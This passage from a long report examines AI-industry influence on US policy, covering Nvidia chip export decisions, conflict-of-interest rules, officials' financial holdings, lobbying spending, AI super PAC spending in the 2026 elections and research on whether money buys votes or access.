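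The largest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company. According to the government's timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of being late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. By Trump's account, diplomatic concerns delayed enforcement more than Nvidia's profits did.

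*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them. That doesn't rule out sales to smugglers whom the company didn't check closely. Nvidia earns as much from a smuggler's front company as from any other buyer, so without a risk of punishment it has little financial reason to check more closely. Huang also described new tracking software and a new chief compliance officer, and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

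### How the two trades compare

France gave up its sale to Pakistan, so the prospect of profit doesn't always prevent control. But comparing just two cases, reactors and chips, can't show how much profit matters, because the trades differ in other ways, some of which make chips easier to control and others harder.

AI chips have fewer sellers than reactors did. In 1975, seven governments had to agree to restrict sales before a reactor buyer ran out of alternatives. Nvidia and AMD are both American, and Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. China's own chip makers are the main exception. By Gheorghe's reasoning, the United States should therefore find chips easier to control than reactors, and competition from other exporters can't explain its reversals. Those reversals must come mostly from Washington's own politics or its dealings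 with Beijing.

Nvidia's lobbying and the trade negotiations with China probably both contributed to the H20 and H200 decisions. Nvidia got much of what it lobbied for, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But the United States was also negotiating a trade truce and needed Chinese rare earth metals, and Lutnick publicly linked the return of H20 sales to that bargain. Either influence might have been enough, and the public record doesn't yet show why the government decided as it did. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

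The law also leaves chip exports more exposed to lobbying than reactor exports. Before an American company can export a reactor, the United States must have a formal cooperation agreement with the buyer's country. Congress can block these agreements, and each significant export needs further permission. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, counts agreements with 22 countries and a few other partners. Chip exports need only a Commerce Department licence, so a company can concentrate on persuading a few officials or the president. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips.

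A reactor sale is easy to detect because a power reactor takes years to build and inspectors can count its fuel. Chips are more like the parts Khan bought, which were small enough to ship quietly and useful in ordinary industry. Chips are also harder to control because a Chinese company can rent them in Malaysia without importing anything, which has no nuclear parallel. The profit motive gives many more people a reason to exploit these problems, though it didn't create them.

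The sums are also far larger for AI chips. Contemporary estimates put the German deal with Brazil at about $4 billion or more, roughly $25 billion in today's money, spread over some fifteen years. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter alone (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Licensed sales of H200-type chips to China brought in only $2.4 billion of that, or about 2%, and Nvidia expects to reach $130 billion next quarter without any such sales. The new rule on data centres could cost far more, since the investment bank Jefferies estimates $44 billion to $62 billion in lost data centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. The administration issued the rule anyway, a week after Huang's resignation had drawn attention to smuggling.

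Governments profited from nuclear exports too. The US government sold enriched uranium to foreign reactor owners, and the French state owned much of its nuclear industry. Taking a share of the revenue from each approved chip sale is more unusual, because it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, accused the administration of gambling with national security to raise revenue. If the 25% applied to all $2.4 billion, the government has received about $600 million so far. That is a tiny fraction of federal income, so diplomacy and Nvidia's lobbying probably explain the approvals better. Licences for the United Arab Emirates raise a different question, because Emirati money went into a Trump family company while the country was seeking American chips.

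The nuclear exporters agreed on common rules more than twenty years after Eisenhower's speech, and about twenty months after India's nuclear test alarmed them into acting. In 1978 Congress required most buyers of American reactors to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, even though exporters in other countries didn't yet demand it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar condition only in 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India from that condition at Washington's request, which opened a large market to American, French and Russian reactor builders.

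The United States moved faster on chips because it needed fewer partners. Within a year of the first US controls, Japan and the Netherlands had limited their own exports of chipmaking machines. But a government that can make rules quickly on its own can also easily undo them. The United States has imposed, loosened or replaced its main limits on chip sales to China at least six times since October 2022.

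## What financial disclosures and ethics waivers show

Financial disclosures and ethics waivers show that while the Trump administration was deciding which Nvidia chips could go to China, the president owned Nvidia shares and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had stakes in hundreds of technology companies. American law treats the two men very differently.

### The conflict-of-interest law

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take a substantial part in a government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as the official's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five for a wilful violation. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires officials to step aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable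 effect" on those interests.

The ban covers only "particular matters", such as a contract with one company or a rule for a single industry, like a limit on AI chip exports. It does not cover broad policies that affect many different groups, such as a general tax reform.

The ban doesn't apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, according to the definitions published on GovInfo. The Justice Department argued in 1974 that applying such a rule to a president could stop him from carrying out his constitutional duties. An ordinary official can pass a decision to a colleague, but only the president can sign or veto a bill. Presidents must still publish a list of their assets every year and report most share trades within 45 days.

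The ban covered Sacks, but as a special government employee. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes* defines this status as temporary government work, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Sacks took no government salary and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded.

An official who wants to keep an investment and still work on matters that affect it can ask for an ethics waiver. The official must first fully disclose the investment to whoever appointed them. That person can then grant the waiver by deciding, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Presidents have delegated many of these decisions for their own appointees to the White House's top lawyer, who also works for the president.

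Congress set no figure for "substantial". The ethics office's regulations allow the decision-maker to consider both the value of a holding and its share of the official's total assets, and these two measures can support different decisions. A $10 million stake is half the wealth of an official with $20 million, but only 1% of the wealth of an official with $1 billion. The billionaire can more easily get a waiver, although a rule that doubled the stake's value would earn either official $10 million.

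### David Sacks's waivers

The White House granted Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both to March 2025, but the White House didn't post the AI waiver online until June 13, according to Axios (2025).

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could work on rules for the whole industry, but the phrase doesn't extend to a decision about one company, such as a contract. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the White House reasoned that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and that what remained was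 under 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House didn't publish the total value of his investment assets. If it was $1 billion, he could have kept up to $38 million in crypto.

Sacks and Craft sold or agreed to sell AI-related stakes, including those in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House said he had sold, or was selling, more than 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a concern. The New York Times then counted 708 remaining technology investments in his filings, held directly or through Craft, and classed 449 of them as AI-related.

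The two figures differ because they use different definitions of an AI company. The White House put 11 of the 449 in its AI category and listed the other 438, including 41 with "AI" in their names, as software or hardware makers. Officials wrote in one waiver that many of the software companies didn't yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that many probably would. The New York Times counted companies that advertised AI products or services, as most software companies now do, so its count may include businesses that AI policy would barely affect.

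The number of companies also doesn't show how much money was at stake, because one large holding can be worth more than 400 small ones. Sacks's public filings don't give the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales. The New York Times was able to value one crypto investment from other records. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which works with issuers of stablecoins, digital currencies meant to stay worth one dollar. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, that stake would have been worth more than $130 million. Sacks had supported a law expected to expand the stablecoin business, and BitGo advertised that its service suited the new rules. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be true, but the law could still help BitGo by helping the whole industry.

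Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in government, goes further in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accusing Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit the industry.

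Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, and that the job had cost him a lot of money. His sale of his xAI stake makes this plausible. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion in March 2025, when he merged it with his social network, and at $250 billion when SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Special government employees such as Sacks also can't use a tax break that lets regular officials postpone tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict. Even so, Sacks still had a financial interest in the investments he kept.

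Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. The crypto waiver records only that the White House consulted the office and made the decision itself. Warren asked the office what it had advised. The Lever notes that Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver.

Another dispute concerned how long Sacks could stay. Senator Warren and seven other lawmakers calculated that he would have reached his 130-day limit on July 25, 2025, if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Their letter, published by Warren's office (2025), noted that any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it.

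Sacks no longer runs White House AI policy. By June 2026 he was co-chair of the president's science and technology council, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day work. In October, Trump made the national intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, the new AI czar, according to Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The law also allows waivers for special government employees on advisory committees if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, so even a large holding can be acceptable.

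Craft's president and its chief operating officer are also two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. Hashim (2026) found this in a company filing and reported it in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*.

Members of the Atomic Energy Commission could not hold outside jobs, a rule that would have stopped Sacks from remaining a partner at Craft. But the commission also had part-time advisers with outside careers. Its first General Advisory Committee included Hood Worthington, an engineer at DuPont, the wartime contractor at Hanford. Sacks was unusual in how many companies he had invested in while helping to lead policy.

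### The president's shares

CBS News' *3,600 stock trades in 3 months* (2026) reports that Trump's accounts made about 3,600 trades in the first three months of 2026, worth between $212 million and $695 million, a sum it calls unprecedented for a sitting president. The estimate is so wide because officials report the value of each trade as a range, such as $1,001 to $15,000.

The president's Nvidia holding grew at least tenfold in 20 months. The Washington Post put it at $615,000 to $1.3 million at the end of 2024 and $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). Nvidia's share price rose much less, so most of the growth must have come from buying more shares. ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) shows that he had bought heavily by the end of December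 2025, the month he said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China.

Trump probably stood to gain only a modest amount from that decision. Licensed chip sales to China recently made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. If permission to sell raised the share price by 2%, a holding of $13 million to $62 million would gain between $260,000 and $1.2 million. Forbes estimated Trump's fortune at $7.3 billion in 2025, so even $62 million would be less than 1% of it. The president might have qualified for a waiver, if he had needed one, under the reasoning the White House applied to Sacks's crypto.

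The White House defends the trades by saying that independent financial institutions manage the investments and that neither Trump nor his family can influence which securities they buy or sell. *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, who warns that a president might trade on secret government information or choose policies that raise the value of shares he already owns. Independent managers greatly reduce the risk of trading on secrets, provided that nobody passes them information. They do much less to prevent a president from favouring his own shares when he sets policy, because he can see from his disclosures that he owns Nvidia.

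A blind trust is meant to deal with both dangers. Under US ethics rules, an independent trustee approved by the Office of Government Ethics takes over the assets and can sell them without telling the official what has replaced them. After enough sales, the official no longer knows whether a decision would help a company they own shares in. Several earlier presidents, including Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, used blind trusts. Barack Obama kept most of his money in government bonds and index funds, which few individual decisions could affect much. The White House says independent managers run Trump's accounts, but the accounts aren't blind trusts.

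A trade's date alone is weak evidence of insider trading. Mollman reports that Trump's accounts bought up to $350,000 of Nvidia stock on September 2, the same day the company signed an agreement to acquire the AI platform Hugging Face. But EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026) reports that CNBC counted at least 103 Nvidia trades between January 2025 and August 2026, or about one every four trading days. With so many trades, some will fall on the day of important news by chance. Investigators would need to know who ordered the trades and whether those made before good news did better than the rest.

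Virginia Canter of the Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal advocacy group often critical of Trump, told Newsweek that when a president actively trades, it looks as though he is using inside information. But Mollman notes that the disclosure doesn't establish that Trump directed any trade, used inside information or gained from a particular decision.

### The family's businesses and the Emirates

The Trump family's companies are harder to separate from the president than shares in an investment account, and several have links to AI. Trump Media, the president's social media company, agreed in December 2025 to merge with a nuclear fusion developer that hopes to power AI data centres. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in xAI and the defence technology company Anduril. Eric Trump co-founded American Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency miner whose majority owner, Hut 8, also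 builds AI data centres.

The most serious allegations concern World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trumps founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's envoy to the Middle East. In late January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyer paid half up front, of which $187 million went to Trump family companies. Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted American chips, and MGX, a state-backed investment firm.

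| Date | Business deals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoon's company agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty on January 16, four days before Trump takes office | The departing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit Emirati purchases |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces on May 1 that MGX will use its stablecoin to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance | The Trump administration drops the rule and agrees to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips |
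| October 2025 | | The Commerce Department issues the first licences under the agreement, for American companies' projects in the Emirates |
| November 2025 | | The department allows G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips |

The stablecoin deal was valuable too. An issuer takes in dollars, gives the customer digital coins, and keeps the interest the dollars earn until the customer redeems the coins. At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year.

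Tahnoon's company invested in the president's family business before the new administration decided on the chips, and a company Tahnoon chaired later received some of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Eric Trump signed the agreement, so at least one member of the family knew about the investment. The public might have wanted to know while the government was negotiating, but found out a year later from journalists.

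World Liberty denied any connection between the investment and the chips, and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about it and that his sons were handling the business. In a separate investigation in September 2025, The New York Times reported that Witkoff had argued for giving chips to the Emirates while his family's company was getting Emirati money. But the newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one deal for the other.

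There are other explanations for the approvals. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Sacks, who negotiated the chip agreement, argued in general that the United States would win if the world used American AI, though some White House officials feared that China could get access to the chips through the Emirates. American cooperation with G42 began before Trump returned to office. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024 after talks with the Biden administration, which wanted G42 to cut its ties with China.

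On the same day that the Commerce Department approved chips for G42, it approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. No similar Saudi investment in World Liberty is known, which suggests that the Emirates might have got their chips without one. But the comparison is imperfect, because a developer with Saudi connections pays to use the Trump name, and a Saudi state fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law.

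Evidence that the investment changed policy would have to come from inside the government or the companies, such as messages linking the two deals, testimony about what the president knew in May 2025, or drafts showing that officials became more generous after learning of the money. Without such evidence, the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, but the sequence of events is a strong reason to look for that evidence. The Constitution bars officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this ban covers income from a president's businesses.

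### Cabinet members and Congress

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs the council that coordinates Trump's energy policy, which includes finding power for AI data centres. He made his fortune in software, and Microsoft bought his company, Great Plains Software, in 2001 for about $1.1 billion in shares. He later co-founded Arthur Ventures, which invests in software businesses. Before the Senate voted on his nomination, Burgum had to disclose his assets and sign a public agreement on what he would sell. Sacks's post didn't need Senate approval. A company Burgum sold 25 years ago is much weaker evidence of a conflict than a current stake in a company affected by his decisions would be.

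Section 208 covers the financial interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children, though a parent may care just as much about an adult child's wealth. This gap matters in the case of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses chip exports. He ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald and transferred his shares to trusts for his adult children. A related company, the property broker Newmark, arranges finance for data centres.

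Members of Congress can own shares in companies that their votes affect. They must report trades within 45 days, and the usual penalty for a late report is $200. In July 2022 Paul Pelosi, husband of then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, sold 25,000 Nvidia shares as Congress prepared to pass large subsidies for chip makers. He lost about $341,000 on the sale and missed a very large later rise in the share price, though critics found the sale suspicious.

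Economists have tested whether members of Congress profit from what they know when they trade shares. Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that shares bought by senators in the 1990s beat the market by a wide margin. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2022) found no such advantage in trades made after Congress tightened the rules in 2012. These studies don't test whether shareholdings affect votes, and a senator whose shares did badly might still have voted to protect them.

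### Moving between government and companies

Several Biden officials went to work for AI companies. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, both joined Anthropic. OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji, who had coordinated the White House's work on chip subsidies, as its chief economist. It also hired Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, to lead its national security policy.

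Under Trump, people have moved from the AI industry into government. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments. Axios describes Krishnan and David Sacks as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally. Many senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old department on anything. But former officials can usually advise a new employer from the first day, as long as they don't contact the government themselves.

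The Biden administration's record doesn't fit well with the idea that officials go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it. Chhabra helped shape chip export limits that cost Nvidia sales. Anthropic supports such limits, so it may have hired him because they already agreed. The limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a strict rule can benefit a company too. Officials' later jobs don't show whether they had those jobs in mind when they made policy.

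Britain has a similar case. Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit as prime minister in 2023 and set up a government institute to test AI models. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs at the time warned that people might think he was giving the companies unfair access and influence. It told him not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

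Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral, a French developer of AI models, and bought founders' shares for less than €200. By the end of 2023 the shares were worth around €20 million on paper. That year he campaigned against strict rules for AI models in the European Union's AI Act and warned that the law could kill Mistral. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, presented the episode as an example of the industry's privileged access. O denied having a conflict of interest.

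The French case provides better evidence of influence than most disclosures, because O had a stake, argued publicly for the change, and his former government then argued for something similar. But France had its own reasons to protect a rare European competitor to the American companies, and Germany also had an AI company to protect. The final law kept binding requirements for general-purpose models, with lighter ones for many open models, so the campaign only partly succeeded.

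### Decisions that cost the owners money

The Trump administration has several times made decisions that hurt its officials' own investments, which would rarely happen if share ownership determined policy. It stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, causing the company to write off about $4.5 billion. Its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could cost Nvidia far more. If Trump still owned $62 million of Nvidia stock and the price fell 5%, he would have lost about $3 million.

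These decisions count against the simplest version of the accusation, but they don't show that the president's money never mattered. A president might accept a loss when a scandal forces him to act and still favour his investments when few people are watching. He might also care more about his family's companies than about a small part of his share portfolio.

Disclosures prove that officials were exposed to a conflict of interest, but they don't show why the officials acted as they did or what they would have done without the investments. To tell whether an official acted from belief or self-interest, investigators would need the drafts, messages and testimony behind the decision. Congress used this kind of evidence in 1955 to learn what Adolphe Wenzell had done for the utilities in the Dixon-Yates affair.

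## What studies of lobbying, election money and access have measured

Lobbying reports and campaign filings cover a whole industry, unlike an official's disclosures, which concern one person. Researchers have used these reports and filings, along with experiments and interviews, to look for signs that money changes what politicians do. The best-designed studies are about industries other than AI.

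### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Six of the companies with the most at stake in AI policy spent about $19 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026. Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. In the third quarter Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

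Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but they are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was more than 8,000 times what it had just spent on lobbying. The six technology companies together spend about $75 million a year, which is similar to what makers of nuclear missiles spend. The eleven contractors working on Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman, spent about $60 million a year on lobbying in 2019 and 2020.

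Companies' lobbying reports don't show how much of this money goes toward AI. American law requires companies to report their total spending and list the subjects they lobbied on, but not to divide the total among those subjects. Meta's $6 million, for example, also covers lobbying on subjects such as privacy and children's safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, but that figure may include pay for other work, because lobbyists' reports that list AI often list other subjects too.

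Lobbying can also be measured by counting lobbyists. The campaign group Public Citizen found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of those registered federally, reported lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Moore (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* includes anyone who reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in the year, so a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as someone who works for OpenAI full time. Only 30% of the lobbyists worked for software and services companies, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Many of the others worked for health care, media, finance, manufacturing and defence companies, which often want different things from AI developers. The number of AI lobbyists has grown by nearly 170% in three years, partly because more industries now use AI.

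The count also leaves out some people who lobby. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, someone who spends less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client over three months doesn't count as that client's lobbyist. Nvidia's Jensen Huang could therefore bargain with President Trump over the government's share of chip sales without registering, as long as such work took up less than 20% of his time. GAO reviews a sample of lobbying reports, but the law doesn't require it to check whether they cover all the lobbying that took place.

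Public Citizen's figures on lobbyists show that AI companies have plenty of people available to argue their case. Public Citizen also believes that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but its figures don't establish that. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and it might have failed to regulate AI even with half as many lobbyists.

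European figures are broader still, covering lobbying on all digital policy. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of members of the European Parliament. Meta was again the biggest spender, at €10 million. These totals come from companies' own entries in the EU's public register, and the share that concerned AI is as uncertain as it is in Washington.

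### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Two networks with opposite aims dominated the spending, and each has separate arms to back Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic.

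Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs, on the condition that none of it goes toward influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), of which only $20 million had come from Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

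Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total much higher, at more than $180 million given by AI companies and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and political nonprofits before the elections. Some of that money was never meant for campaigns, and some remained unspent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections.

The $79 million leaves out state elections, where Meta has concentrated its spending. The New York Times reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million through several committees, including one for Republicans in Texas and another for Democrats in Illinois. States have led AI regulation for the past three years, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, so their legislators are a sensible target for a company that wants fewer rules.

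The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of frontier models. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, and Public First spent even more to support him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million on this one. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

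| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District, House | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
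| Montana 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In South Carolina, AI super PAC money may have hurt Graham, the candidate it was meant to help. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". AI was unpopular with voters, who rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost anyway.

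Both networks largely stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why winning races isn't the same as having influence

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, said that its side won 86 of the 93 races it entered this year, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing losing candidates.

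Even in close races, the effect of the money is uncertain, because nobody knows how those races would have gone without it. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit when he lost. Brown ran again in 2026, and won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. The national mood probably mattered more than the advertising both times, so neither result shows how much influence the money had.

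The New York primary shows a different problem. It counts as a win for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the state AI law that Bores wrote (KERA News, 2026). Leading the Future had kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress and helped another get in. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him (Fortune, 2026), so the result might have been the same without either network.

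The campaign could still have affected politicians elsewhere. An expert interviewed by Fortune said that such spending is partly a signal to others. If a legislator in another state dropped an AI bill for fear of $8 million in hostile advertising, no election result would show it. Public First's $15 million sent the opposite signal, that supporters of regulation would have help. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare legislators who faced a credible threat with similar ones who didn't, and see which of them later sponsored AI bills.

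### Votes and meetings

Economists and political scientists have tested for decades whether donations change votes. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. Donors tend to back politicians who already agree with them, so a study would overstate the effect of donations if it didn't account for the politician's party and beliefs and the interests of the district.

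These studies could also miss influence that occurs before a bill reaches a recorded vote. A lobbyist who persuades a committee chair not to hold a hearing doesn't need to change anyone's vote.

Lobbying can be worth the money to a company even if it almost never changes the outcome. Kang (2016) estimated in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* that energy companies' lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the average return was above 130% because so much money depended on the policies. Similarly, if an AI law would cost a company $10 billion, lobbying that cuts the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 million to the company, or about five times Anthropic's lobbying spending for a quarter.

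*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington. The side with more money did only slightly better than its opponents, partly because rich organisations were often on both sides. Defending the status quo was a much larger advantage than having more money. Federal law places few binding requirements on frontier AI companies, so a company that dislikes regulation often needs only to prevent Congress from acting. That is easier than getting Congress to pass new rules, which Anthropic says it wants.

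Access is easier to test than votes because researchers can run an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The organisation randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations, and described the members to the other offices only as constituents.

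The legislator or chief of staff agreed to take part in 12.5% of the cases where the office knew about the donations, and 2.4% of the cases where it didn't. Including other senior staff, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Random assignment rules out the usual objection that donors and politicians already agreed, because the same kinds of people were asking in both groups. The numbers are small, though, since 12.5% represents about eight of 64 offices.

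The experiment measured who got a meeting. It didn't test whether a meeting changed anyone's vote, and it didn't involve AI. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can probably see a senator without donating, so donations may affect access less for the largest AI companies than for ordinary donors. The companies' critics are more likely to need a donation to get a meeting, since legislators have limited time and may not spend any of it on a university researcher with no money to give.

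*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

### Interviews, hearings and public comments

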